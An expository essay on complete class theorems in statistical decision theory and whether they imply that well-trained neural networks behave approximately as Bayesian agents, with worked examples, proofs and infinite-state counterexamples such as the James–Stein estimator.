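# Do non-dominated learned policies have to be approximately Bayesian?

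## The claim and the decision theory behind it

Complete class theorems are results in statistical decision theory, the mathematics of making good choices under uncertainty. The statistician Abraham Wald proved the first of them around the 1940s. They show that, under certain conditions, a decision rule is Bayesian if no other rule does better in every possible state of the world. "Bayesian" here means that the rule can be reached by assigning probabilities to the possible states, updating them on the evidence, and choosing the action with the lowest expected loss.

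Some writers on artificial intelligence apply this result to machines. They argue that training a neural network is a search for behaviour that scores well, so enough training should remove any behaviour that an alternative beats in every situation, and what remains should look Bayesian. If they are right, the result would be very useful, because developers can test a network in only a tiny share of the situations it will meet, but anyone who knew a Bayesian agent's starting probabilities and aims could work out what it would do in the rest. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines a similar argument, whose conclusion is about expected utility (expected loss with the sign reversed). Bales thinks the simple version of that argument fails. The paper also lists usefulness for prediction as a separate premise, since an abstract model of an AI system has little point if it doesn't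 help anyone predict what the system will do.

### An umbrella problem

A person looks out of the window and decides whether to take an umbrella. The day will either be rainy or dry. Each of these is a *state*, a way the world might be, specified as fully as the decision requires. The *observation* is whether the sky is dark or clear, and the *actions* are taking the umbrella and leaving it. A *loss* is a number for how badly an action turns out in a given state, so lower is better. Taking the umbrella has a loss of 2 in either state. Leaving it has a loss of 0 on a dry day and 10 on a rainy one. The sky is a useful but imperfect guide, because it is dark on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones.

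A *policy* maps each possible observation to an action, or to probabilities of actions if the person is willing to toss a coin. The *risk* of a policy is its expected loss in one given state:

risk(state, policy) = sum over observations of P(observation | state) × loss(state, action chosen)

For the policy "take it if the sky is dark", the risk in the rainy state is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, and in the dry state it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4. There are only four policies that don't randomize.

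| Policy | Risk if it rains | Risk if it stays dry | Average risk if rain has probability 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Take it if dark | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.36 |
| Never take it | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Take it if clear | 8.4 | 1.6 | 3.64 |

One policy *dominates* another if it has no higher risk in any state and lower risk in at least one. "Take it if dark" dominates "take it if clear" because it has lower risk on both rainy and dry days. No policy dominates any of the other three. Even "never take it" is not dominated, because it has zero risk on dry days and no other policy can have less. A policy that no other policy dominates is called *non-dominated* or, in statistics, *admissible*. A set of policies is a *complete class* if every policy outside it is dominated by one inside it. If we exclude policies that decide by coin toss, the first three rows of the table form a complete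 class.

The example so far has not assumed any probability of rain. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states, held before the observation, and a *Bayes policy* for that prior minimizes the risk averaged over it. With a 30% prior on rain, the Bayes policy is "take it if dark". Updating the prior after seeing the sky gives the same policy. A dark sky raises the probability of rain from 30% to 63%, a clear sky lowers it to just under 10%, and the umbrella is worth taking whenever that probability is above 20%.

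Other priors give other Bayes policies. "Always take it" is best if the prior probability of rain is above 1/2, and "never take it" is best if it is below 1/17. No prior makes "take it if clear" best.

### A neural network as a policy

Most of the networks discussed here are *transformers*, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of items, such as pieces of words, combines information from the earlier positions, and outputs a probability for each possible next item. It is a *predictor* as defined above, a policy whose actions are forecasts.

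Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* describes machine learning as an optimization algorithm searching a space of candidate models for one that does well on the training data by some measure. The usual algorithm is *gradient descent*. It calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights (its internal numbers) would alter the loss on a batch of examples, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The usual measure for predictors is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

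Many of the experiments on this question study *in-context learning*, in which a network gets better at a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Suppose a researcher has two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time. For each training sequence, the researcher picks a coin at random, flips it repeatedly and trains the network to forecast the next flip. The state is the chosen coin, and the observation is the flips so far. If the first three flips are heads, the biased coin is about 85% likely. The best forecast for a fourth head is then 84%, the average of the two coins' rates weighted by how likely each coin now is. This is the *posterior predictive*, the forecast made by updating a prior on the data and averaging the predictions of all the states.

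The even odds between the coins are the *task prior*, the distribution the training tasks came from. A complete class theorem guarantees only that *some* prior fits a non-dominated policy, and that prior may not be the task prior.

### Who makes the claim, and how firmly

The best-known statement of the claim, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, is about "agents" in general. It appeared on Arbital, a wiki-style site that hosted many early explanations of AI alignment. The argument starts from the observation that violations of probability theory or decision theory correspond to visibly wasteful behaviour. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for a taxi each time, ends up back in Berkeley and $150 poorer. Staying put dominates the round trip. Optimization that is strong and general enough should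 remove such behaviour wherever a better alternative takes little computation to find, even if the optimization doesn't aim at rationality. A reinforcement learner, for example, gets more reward without the taxi rides.

Arbital then narrows the conclusion considerably. Full coherence requires too much computation for any real agent. For example, an agent asked for the probability of a theorem, and then for the probability that both the theorem and a certain lemma are true, may give a higher number the second time because the lemma suggests how a proof might go. This is incoherent, since a conjunction cannot be more probable than one of its parts. Arbital defends the weaker claim that humans will not be able to predict, specifically and in advance, any large violation of this sort, because any violation simple enough for us to foresee would take little enough computation for the agent to eliminate.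 Even this claim has loopholes. Some predictable incoherences might do the agent no harm, and some training methods might overlook a particular kind. An unknown framework might be better than probability theory, and a system might become powerful by running fixed algorithms with enormous computing power, without being highly optimized. Arbital advises developers not to make Bayesian coherence a "load bearing premise" of a safety plan without further safeguards.

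*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, relies mostly on informal examples. But to explain why a non-dominated strategy must weigh outcomes by something like probabilities, Yudkowsky cites Wald's complete class theorem as "the real argument", and admits to not knowing how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. The conclusion about machines is again hedged, with probabilities, utilities and expected utility offered as the "interim answer" to what a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence might look like to us, at least approximately, by default and barring special cases.

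Yudkowsky was blunter in the comments under Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which objects that the theorem takes complete preferences for granted. He asked for a concrete example of a powerful system that can steer the future, that nobody can view as Bayesian, and that is not dominated. The example had to specify what the system prefers, what it observes and what it then does. The dispute about the theorem's assumptions continues. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) objects that the theorem assumes a utility function from the start.

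*Complete Class* (Abram Demski, 2018) tries to justify decision theory itself and makes no claim about trained networks. The better-known justifications are betting arguments. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry, has paid $1.20 for a guaranteed $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. A *money pump* similarly guarantees a loss for someone with circular preferences, as in the taxi example.

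Demski grants that the Dutch book and money pump arguments are useful in practice but thinks they fail under close inspection. The first in effect defines belief as willingness to bet, and the second defines preference as willingness to pay. Both therefore depend on hypothetical games with an exploiter, which are not the decisions people actually face, so it is unclear why someone who will never meet the bookmaker should care. The complete class theorem needs no bookmaker, and Demski argues that it can expose irrationality by helping the agent instead of exploiting it. For example, one can show someone who takes an umbrella only under clear skies a policy that does better in both rain and dry weather.

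Demski's essay covers only finite problems, and Demski warns that the case for Bayesianism is weaker without that restriction. The standard set-up also assumes some probabilities, for each observation and for the coin tosses, though Demski sketches ways to do without them. One commenter objected that the theorem shows how to rationalize a good policy as Bayesian after the fact, which is no evidence that a Bayesian process produced it. Demski basically agreed.

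John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, connected the decision theory to neural networks. *Selection Theorems* (2021) defines a selection theorem as any result about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour, and counts machine learning training as such a process, along with natural selection and economic profit. Coherence theorems are the leading example, although Wentworth adds that neither their assumptions nor their conclusions have quite the right form for real agents. A companion essay, *Some existing selection theorems*, states that selection should produce an approximately Bayesian maximizer of expected utility if the space of strategies is rich enough, the selection process can find the dominating strategies, and the theorem's assumptions fit that process.

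A weaker version of the claim appears in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which concludes only that there will be some pressure towards coherence, with no guarantee that advanced systems end up coherent. The most recent related result, in Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), does not require optimality. It starts from agents that merely do well on average and reduces prediction to a choice between two bets. Suppose one bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that picks the worse bet 4% of the time wins 77.6% of the time instead of 80%, a relative shortfall of 3%. Conversely, an agent with a small shortfall must rarely pick the worse bet when the difference between the bets is large, so its memory has to distinguish histories that call for different bets. Nayebi proves that low average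 shortfall forces belief-like memory of this kind, but only for the distinctions that the tasks test.

### The argument in four steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument for a neural network with each inference separated. Assembled from their parts, it runs:

1. Strong training yields a non-dominated policy.
2. A non-dominated policy is a Bayes policy for some prior.
3. The network therefore behaves as if it had that prior.
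4. It is therefore approximately a Bayesian agent, off the training distribution too.

Step 1 is a premise about training. In the umbrella problem, it means expecting that anyone who takes the umbrella only under clear skies will stop with practice, because the opposite habit does better in every kind of weather.

Step 2 is the complete class theorem and belongs to mathematics.

Step 3 applies the mathematics to the network. Someone who never carries an umbrella, whatever is going on in their head, acts like a person who thinks the chance of rain is below one in 17. The "as if" claim leaves the internal workings open, and Bales holds that it is enough for predicting behaviour.

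Step 4 extends the prediction to new situations, and most of the safety interest lies in this step. Suppose someone takes an umbrella on dark mornings and leaves it on clear ones, and we attribute to them a 30% prior on rain. They then get a barometer, which falls on 60% of rainy mornings and 10% of dry ones. Given the weather, its reading is independent of how the sky looks. On a clear morning with a falling barometer, the probability of rain is 39%, above the 20% at which the umbrella becomes worth taking. If the person really is a Bayesian agent with that prior and knows how reliable the barometer is, we can predict that they will take the umbrella, even if we have never seen them use a barometer.

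## The theorem for finitely many states

Step 2 of the argument, that a non-dominated policy is Bayes for some prior, has a short proof when there are finitely many states. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that, under some weak conditions, for every policy that is not Bayes there is a Bayes policy with no higher risk in any state. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, studied problems with finitely many distributions and decisions. The proof below is geometric and mostly follows Rougier's (2015) lecture notes, *Statistical Decision Theory*.

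### Two coins and one flip

A guesser has either a low coin, which lands heads with probability 0.2, or a high coin, which lands heads with probability 0.8. The guesser flips the coin once and guesses which kind it is, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The two kinds of coin are the states. With two possible observations and two actions, there are four deterministic policies.

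| Policy | Risk with the low coin | Risk with the high coin | Average risk if the high coin has prior probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess low | 0 | 1 | p |
| Always guess high | 1 | 0 | 1 − p |
| Follow the flip (heads: high, tails: low) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Defy the flip (heads: low, tails: high) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

We can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its two risks, so points further down and to the left are better. A guesser can also randomize. Tossing a fair coin to choose between "always low" and "always high" gives risks (0.5, 0.5), halfway between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Mixtures of all four policies fill a diamond whose corners are the four policies' points. This diamond is the *risk set*, the set of all risk vectors that the available policies can achieve.

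The risk set has a similar shape in larger problems. A problem with a actions and m observations has a^m deterministic policies. A policy might instead randomize after it receives the observation, but the lecture chapter *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* proves that any such policy is equivalent to a lottery over the deterministic ones. The risk set is therefore always a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides and finitely many corners.

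### From a prior to a non-dominated policy

The easy direction is that a Bayes policy is non-dominated if its prior gives every state positive weight. A policy that dominated it would have lower risk in at least one state and no higher risk in the others. Because every state has positive weight, that policy would also have lower average risk under the prior. But a Bayes policy minimizes this average, so no policy can dominate it.

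The positive weights are essential, because a Bayes policy can be dominated if its prior gives some state zero weight. Suppose the high coin is replaced with a two-headed one, and a guesser is certain from the start that the coin is two-headed. Always guessing "two-headed" has zero risk in that state, so it is a Bayes policy for this prior. Following the flip also has zero risk there, because a two-headed coin never lands tails. With the low coin, following the flip has a risk of 0.2, while always guessing "two-headed" has a risk of 1. Following the flip therefore dominates always guessing "two-headed".

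### From a non-dominated policy to a prior

For the other direction, we start with a non-dominated policy and need to find a prior under which it is Bayes. Let r = (r₁, …, r_k) be the policy's risks in the k states. In the coin example, the policy of following the flip has r = (0.2, 0.2).

The risk set is *convex*, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If a guesser uses policy A with probability q and policy B otherwise, the risk in each state is q times A's risk plus (1 − q) times B's. As q goes from 0 to 1, these risks trace the segment from B's point to A's.

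The *region of improvements* contains every point, reachable or not, that has no coordinate above the matching coordinate of r and at least one below it. For following the flip, this is the quadrant below and to the left of (0.2, 0.2), excluding the corner. Any policy with risks in this region would dominate the original one. Since the original is non-dominated, the region and the risk set have no point in common. The region is also convex, because a mixture of two improvements on r is an improvement on r.

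The *separating hyperplane theorem* applies to any two convex sets with no common point. It states that some flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) has one set on each side of it, though the sets may touch it. In symbols, there are weights w₁, …, w_k, not all zero, and a number c such that

w₁x₁ + … + w_kx_k ≤ c for every x in the region of improvements

w₁s₁ + … + w_ks_k ≥ c for every s in the risk set

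For following the flip, one such surface is the line where the two risks add up to 0.4, with both weights equal to 1. The risks of "always low" add up to 1, and those of "defy the flip" add up to 1.6. Any pair of risks that improves on (0.2, 0.2) adds up to less than 0.4.

None of the weights can be negative. The region of improvements extends downwards without limit, since its points need not be reachable. If w₁ were negative, making x₁ more and more negative would eventually push the sum above c. So every weight is zero or positive, and at least one is positive. Dividing the weights by their total gives non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which is a prior over the k states. The weights form the *normal vector* of the surface, the direction perpendicular to it, so the prior describes the surface's tilt. In the coin example, the weights (1, 1) become the prior (1/2, 1/2).

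It remains to check that the policy is Bayes for this prior. Some points in the region of improvements lie as close to r as we like, so the weighted sum at r is at most c. But r also belongs to the risk set, where the sum is at least c. The sum at r is therefore c, which is the lowest value for any policy.

The surface touches the risk set at r, which makes the policy optimal, so the inequalities have to allow equality. Border (2016) gives examples in *Separating Hyperplane Theorems* of disjoint convex sets that no line can separate strictly. Chaganty (1986) points out in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory* that this direction requires no condition on the risk set when there are finitely many states. Randomization already makes the set convex.

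To show that the Bayes policies form a complete class, we must also show that every policy outside the class is dominated by one inside it. Given any dominated policy, we can list all the policies that do at least as well in every state and choose one with the lowest total risk. The chosen policy dominates the original. No policy dominates the chosen one, because a policy that did would also be on the list and have a lower total risk. By the proof above, the chosen policy is therefore Bayes.

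This argument assumes that a lowest total exists. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) describes a problem where it doesn't. There is one state, the actions are the numbers greater than 0 and at most 1, and the loss is the number chosen. Halving the number always lowers the loss, so every policy is dominated. This cannot happen when losses have a lower bound and the risk set is *closed*, meaning that it includes its own boundary. A polytope is always closed.

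Rougier warns that a non-dominated policy need not dominate a given dominated one. Guessing by coin toss has risks (0.5, 0.5), and following the flip dominates it. Always guessing low is also non-dominated, but switching to it from coin tossing would double the risk with the high coin.

### One policy, many priors

In the last column of the table, following the flip has an average risk of 0.2 whatever p is, while "always low" has p and "always high" has 1 − p. Following the flip is therefore Bayes for every prior that gives the high coin a probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Updating on the flip gives the same range. After heads, the probability of the high coin is 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)), which is at least 1/2 when p is at least 0.2. By symmetry, after tails the probability of the low coin is at least 1/2 when p is at most 0.8. On the graph, (0.2, 0.2) is a corner of the diamond, and many lines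 can touch a corner without cutting into the diamond.

So however long we watch someone follow the flip, we learn only that their prior, if they have one, lies in this range. Two priors in the range can still lead to different guesses when the losses change. Suppose one guesser has a prior of 0.3 on the high coin and another has 0.7. After heads, their probabilities for the high coin are 63% and 90%, so both guess high. If the loss for wrongly guessing high rises from 1 to 3, guessing high is better only when the probability of the high coin is above 75%. After heads, the first guesser now guesses low and the second still guesses high.

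We can infer more about the prior from a policy on an edge of the diamond. Suppose someone guesses low after tails and chooses by a fair coin toss after heads. The risks are (0.1, 0.6), and the only prior that fits is p = 0.2. With that prior, the guesser is indifferent between the two guesses after seeing heads.

A richer observation puts more constraints on behaviour. In a problem from *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, someone draws a ball from one of two urns and has to guess which urn it came from. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. The loss is 10 for failing to recognize urn 1 and 6 for failing to recognize urn 2. Only four of the eight deterministic policies are non-dominated. They are to guess urn 1 never, only on green, on green or blue, and always. All four follow the order in which the colours favour urn 1,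 which is green, then blue, then red. Guessing urn 1 only on green is optimal for any prior probability of urn 1 from about 15% to 55%, and guessing it on green or blue is optimal from about 55% to 71%. For larger problems, *Generation of the Admissible Boundary of a Convex Polytope* gives an algorithm that traces the non-dominated boundary, and lists analysing the sensitivity of decisions to the prior as one application.

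### Priors that give some states zero weight

The separating surface gives weights that are zero or positive, but the easy direction needed them all to be positive. At (0, 1), the risks of "always low", a vertical line touches the diamond without cutting it, and its normal vector puts all the weight on the low coin. This is a counterexample to Rougier's claim that every such normal vector is positive in all its coordinates. The error doesn't affect the theorem in the finite case, because the line can be tilted slightly to make both weights positive. "Always low" is also Bayes for any prior of up to 20% on the high coin, such as 10%.

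A suitable tilt exists for every polytope. The proof uses a 1953 theorem by Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell, which states that every non-dominated point of a closed convex set is a limit of points that are Bayes for all-positive priors. *Topological properties of the efficient point set* (Peleg, 1972) gives a new proof of the theorem.

*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows how this resolves the question for polytopes. The paper is about welfare economics, with people in place of states and utilities in place of losses, but the geometry is the same. For any all-positive prior, the points with the lowest average risk form a *face* of the polytope, such as a corner, an edge or a flat side. A polytope has finitely many faces, and each includes its own boundary. The limit of a sequence of points on these faces must therefore lie on one of them,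 so it is also Bayes for an all-positive prior. With finitely many states, actions and observations, the non-dominated policies are exactly the Bayes policies for priors that rule out no state.

Infinitely many actions can give the risk set a curved boundary, and a non-dominated point may then be Bayes only for priors that give some state zero probability. Suppose the risk set is a disc of radius 1 centred on (1, 1). Its leftmost point, (0, 1), is non-dominated because no other point of the disc has zero risk in the first state. The boundary is vertical there, so moving a small distance t down it lowers the second risk by about t and raises the first by only about t²/2. If the prior gives the second state any positive weight p, this move lowers the average risk once t is small enough, because the reduction of about pt exceeds the increase of about (1 − p)t²/2. So (0, 1) is a Bayes point only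 when p = 0. When p = 0.01, the Bayes point is close to it, at roughly (0.00005, 0.99).

Ordinary forecasting can have the same feature. Suppose the guesser sees no flip and states a probability a for the high coin, with a loss of a² if the coin is low and (1 − a)² if it is high. If the guesser's prior probability for the high coin is p, the best forecast is p. A forecast of zero is non-dominated because it is the only forecast with no loss when the coin is low, but it is the best forecast only if p is zero.

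Che and colleagues found a condition that covers curved sets too. In terms of losses, a policy is non-dominated if and only if it survives a series of rounds. The first round keeps the policies with the lowest average risk under one prior, which may contain zeros. Each later round breaks the remaining ties with a new prior, and the last prior must be positive everywhere. There are never more rounds than states. In the two-headed coin example, a prior that puts all its weight on "two-headed" leaves a tie between always guessing "two-headed" and following the flip. A second prior that allows for other possibilities breaks the tie in favour of following the flip. Statisticians use similar constructions, such as the one in Brown's *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems With Finite Sample Spaces*, which builds a complete class step by step, finding the Bayes policies for a modified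 problem each time. Taking limits of Bayes policies is less reliable, since with three or more states the limit can be dominated.

### Policies that are nearly non-dominated

Training is imperfect, so the claim about neural networks needs an approximate version of the theorem. Let ε ≥ 0. If no policy beats yours by more than ε in every state, then there is a prior under which your average risk is within ε of the lowest possible.

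The proof shifts the earlier picture by ε. Let the region now contain the points that are lower than r by more than ε in every coordinate. The region is convex and, by assumption, no policy reaches it, so a separating surface exists. The weights are again zero or positive, and we can scale them to add up to 1. The region contains points arbitrarily close to (r₁ − ε, …, r_k − ε), where the weighted average is your policy's average risk minus ε, so this amount is at most c. Every available policy has an average risk of at least c, so your policy is within ε of the best.

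The converse also holds, because a rival that did better by more than ε in every state would have an average risk lower by more than ε under every prior.

Suppose a guesser follows the flip but gives the opposite answer by mistake 5% of the time. Their risk is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23 with either coin. No policy has a risk more than 0.03 lower in both states, and for any prior between 0.2 and 0.8, the guesser's average risk is exactly 0.03 above the minimum.

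Duanmu and Roy call a policy *extended admissible* if no available policy beats it by a fixed positive margin in every state. When the number of states is finite, these are exactly the policies that are Bayes for some prior, which may give some states zero probability. With finitely many states, a policy that beats another in every state also beats it by a fixed margin, the smallest of the differences across states.

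This condition is quite weak. Always guessing "two-headed" is extended admissible with ε equal to zero, although its risk with the low coin could be 0.8 lower without raising its risk with the other coin. Near-optimal average risk also doesn't imply near-optimal behaviour. With a prior of 0.21 on the high coin, "always low" has an average risk of 0.21, and the Bayes policy, which follows the flip, has 0.2. But the two policies disagree whenever the coin lands heads, which happens about a third of the time under that prior.

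### What the proof assumes and leaves open

The results above rest on these assumptions:

- **Finitely many states.** With infinitely many, a non-dominated policy may fit no prior at all.
- **One real-valued loss.** Every action in every state has a single number attached, and the proof adds these numbers up across states.
- **A fixed set of states that the policy does not affect.** The proof applies the same weights to every policy. In *Complete Class*, each state settles what every action would lead to, so the agent is uncertain only about which state is the real one. If publishing a forecast changes the chance of the event, the states have to include that reaction.
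- **Free randomization.** Without it the risk set may not be convex, and a non-dominated policy may again fit no prior.
- **A closed risk set.** The step from a non-dominated policy to a prior doesn't use this, but the complete class does.
- **No charge for computation.** Rougier assumes that the policies under comparison take about the same resources to compute, and Duanmu and Roy advise discarding dominated policies "computational issues notwithstanding".

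Even when all of this holds, the theorem does not determine the prior, and the range of priors that fit a policy depends on the loss as well as on the behaviour. If the loss for mistakes about the high coin is doubled, following the flip is still non-dominated, but the range of priors that fit it changes from 0.2–0.8 to 1/9–2/3. The range may also exclude the task prior. If 95% of the coins in training were low, following the flip would still be non-dominated, but with the original loss its average loss in training would be 0.2, against 0.05 for "always low".

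The theorem also implies nothing about how a policy is computed. A two-line table that lists "high" for heads and "low" for tails implements the same policy as a Bayesian who starts from even odds and updates on the flip.

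## Where the theorem weakens with infinitely many states

If a coin's probability of heads can be any number from 0 to 1, there are infinitely many states, so the finite theorem does not cover even simple forecasting problems. In many infinite problems, non-dominated policies are still Bayes, but only under extra conditions. Without those conditions, a non-dominated policy may not be Bayes for any prior, and a policy can be dominated even if it comes arbitrarily close to being Bayes for one.

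### Wald's conditions

Wald's 1947 theorem, that for any policy some Bayes policy does at least as well in every state, needs several conditions. In the version that Duanmu and Roy restate, the states form a *compact* set of numbers or vectors, which means the set is bounded and includes its boundary. The actions are compact in a similar sense, where two actions are close if their losses are close in every state. The loss changes continuously with the state, the probability density of the observation changes continuously with both the state and the observation, and each prior has only one Bayes policy. These conditions also ensure that every Bayes policy is non-dominated.

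*Towards Machine Wald* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2018) describes the idea of the proof as using compactness and continuity to approximate the problem by a finite one. If the states fill a bounded region and neighbouring states have nearly the same risks, a fine grid of states can approximate the full set. The finite theorem then gives a prior on the grid. This approximation can fail if either condition is dropped.

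Compactness matters most when the states and the actions are both unbounded. Suppose a river town may face a flood of any whole number of metres, and must either build a wall of any height or move. A wall has a loss of 0 if it is at least as high as the flood and 1 otherwise. Moving always has a loss of 0.5. No wall or lottery over walls dominates moving, because a high enough flood would almost certainly top the chosen wall. But for any prior, some wall is high enough that the probability of a higher flood is below 1%, so its average loss is below 0.01. Moving is therefore non-dominated, yet under every prior it is at least 0.49 worse than the best policy. If the town knew the maximum height of a flood, a wall of that height would dominate moving.

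Continuity rules out a subtler failure, which Duanmu and Roy illustrate with coins. Each state is a coin whose probability of heads, p, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The policy sees one flip and estimates p, with squared error as its loss. Always answering 0 has a risk of p². This policy is non-dominated because a rival that gives a positive answer after tails does worse on coins that almost never land heads, and a rival that answers 0 after tails and a positive number b after heads does worse whenever p is below b/2.

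Still, always answering 0 is not Bayes for any prior. Any prior over these coins has a positive average p, and always answering with that average gives a lower average loss than always answering 0. Always answering 0 would be Bayes only if the prior put all its weight on a coin that never lands heads, and the states don't include one. Duanmu and Roy make the state space compact by labeling the coins with numbers from 0 to 1 and giving the label 0 to a coin that always lands heads, so the risk jumps at that label. But if the prior puts all its weight on p = 0.01, always answering 0 is only 0.0001 worse than the best policy.

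### Estimating one mean

The standard example of a non-dominated policy that fits no prior comes from estimating the unknown mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1. The policy is to report a single observation, x, as the estimate. With squared error as the loss, its risk is 1 whatever θ is. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) uses these normal distributions as an example of a set of states that is not compact.

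With squared error, the Bayes policy reports the posterior mean, the average of θ after updating on x. Let m(x) be the density of the observation averaged over the prior, and m′(x) its slope. Differentiating the normal density gives

posterior mean = x + m′(x) / m(x)

The posterior mean can equal x everywhere only if m is constant. But a constant positive density over an infinite line integrates to infinity, not 1, so no prior makes reporting x a Bayes policy.

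It can come very close, though. Take a normal prior with mean 0 and variance K, and consider policies that report bx for some number b. The noise in x contributes b² to the risk, and shrinking the estimate contributes (1 − b)²θ². Since θ² averages K under the prior,

average risk = b² + (1 − b)²K

The lowest average risk is K/(K + 1), at b = K/(K + 1). The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the same shrinkage factor, and the resulting policy is the best of all policies for this prior. Reporting x has an average risk of 1, which is 1/(K + 1) higher. At K = 99, the Bayes policy reports 0.99x, and reporting x instead raises the average risk by only 0.01.

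The same calculation helps show that no policy dominates reporting x. Suppose a rival did. Its risk would be at most 1 everywhere and less than 1 somewhere. Because risks are continuous in this problem, its risk would then be below 1 by at least some fixed amount on an interval. Say it is at least 0.1 lower on an interval of length 1 near zero. A normal prior with K = 10,000 gives that interval a probability of about 0.004, so the rival's average risk would be at least about 0.0004 below 1. But the best policy for this prior has an average risk only about 0.0001 below 1, so no such rival exists. The argument works for any interval and any improvement, because as K grows, the largest possible gain shrinks like 1/K, which is faster than the interval's probability shrinks, like 1/√K. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, credit the result for the normal mean to Hodges and Lehmann,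 and more general results to Blyth. Statisticians name this method of proof after Blyth.

### Estimating three means

Now suppose there are three unknown means, with one observation of each, and the loss is the sum of the three squared errors. Reporting the vector of observations, x, has a risk of 3 whatever the means are. Against independent normal priors of variance K, its excess average risk is 3/(K + 1), which is again as small as we like for large K.

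Despite this, reporting x is dominated. Stein discovered this in 1956, and James and Stein later gave an explicit policy that does better:

estimate = (1 − 1/|x|²) x

Here |x|² is the sum of the squares of the three observations. The policy pulls all three estimates towards zero by the same factor, even if the three quantities have nothing to do with one another. Its risk is

3 − E[1/(1 + 2N)]

where E denotes an average and N is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean |θ|²/2. If all three means are zero, N is always 0 and the risk is 2. The risk is about 2.68 when the vector of means is at distance 2 from the origin and about 2.99 at distance 10. It approaches 3 but never reaches it.

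Stein gave a heuristic reason to expect something like this when there are many means. With n means, noise raises the average of |x|² to |θ|² + n, so x is too long on average and shrinking it can help. The comparison that showed reporting x is non-dominated for a single mean also fails with three. Duanmu and Roy point out that a wide normal prior then gives small regions too little weight. The probability of a fixed region shrinks like 1/K^1.5, faster than the largest possible gain, so the comparison no longer rules out an estimator that does better everywhere. With two means, both shrink like 1/K and the comparison is inconclusive, but Stein proved by a different argument that reporting x is non-dominated.

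James and Stein showed that the result doesn't depend on the loss being unbounded, which they say some people had feared. A similar estimator still does better when the loss is a suitable concave function of the squared error, and such a function can be bounded, such as 1 − e^(−x), where x is the squared error. The noise doesn't have to be normal either, as long as its fourth moments are finite. The James–Stein estimator is itself dominated, though James and Stein doubted that any similarly symmetrical estimator does much better.

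So being nearly Bayes doesn't imply being non-dominated, or the reverse. Reporting three observations is within any ε of Bayes for some prior, even though another policy does better in every state. Moving the town is non-dominated but far from Bayes under every prior. A trained network's tiny excess average risk under some convenient prior therefore doesn't show that training has removed all dominated behavior.

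### Weaker versions of the conclusion

After the 1947 theorem, statisticians relaxed the conditions and accepted weaker conclusions. For discrete observations, Wald (1949) dropped the requirement that the set of states be compact. He also introduced policies that are "Bayes in the wide sense": for every ε > 0, there is a prior under which the policy is within ε of the best. The table gives simplified versions of several results from Duanmu and Roy's survey, along with their own.

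| Main conditions | What a non-dominated policy must be |
|---|---|
| Compact states and actions, with continuous risks, losses and densities | Bayes for some prior |
| A compact set of policies, in which risk never jumps up in the limit | Within any ε of Bayes, for a prior that may depend on ε |
| Strictly positive densities, and a strictly convex loss that grows without limit for extreme actions | A limit of Bayes policies |
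| An exponential family (such as normal distributions with known variance), and a continuous loss of the same kind | Bayes for a prior that may be improper |
| Bounded loss and free randomization | Bayes for a finitely additive prior |
| Finite risks and free randomization | Within an infinitesimal of Bayes, for a prior that may use infinitesimal probabilities |

An *improper* prior has weights that add up to infinity, such as a prior that spreads the same density over the whole line. Applying Bayes' rule mechanically to this flat prior gives a posterior centred on x, so reporting x is Bayes in a looser sense, which statisticians call *generalized Bayes*. Reporting x is also the limit, as K grows, of the Bayes policies that report K/(K + 1) times x. Both descriptions hold whether we are estimating one mean or three, so neither shows that a policy is non-dominated.

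Some improper priors give much worse results. Duanmu and Roy consider estimating a normal distribution's standard deviation from n observations when the mean is also unknown, under a loss based on relative entropy. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by n gives the Bayes estimate of the variance under one standard improper prior, and dividing by n − 1 gives the Bayes estimate under another. The second policy beats the first by the same margin in every state, which is 0.19 with two observations.

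*Finitely additive* priors drop the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Such a prior can give every particular flood height a probability of zero, even though some flood is certain. Under that prior, every wall is certain to be too low, so moving is Bayes.

### Repairing the equivalence

For ordinary priors, Duanmu and Roy found a simpler condition than Wald's. If the state space is compact and every policy's risk changes continuously with the state, a policy is extended admissible if and only if it is Bayes. Their result needs no separate conditions on the densities or on how many Bayes policies each prior has. Both compactness and continuity are needed, since the single normal mean is a counterexample when only compactness fails, and the coin problem is one when only continuity fails.

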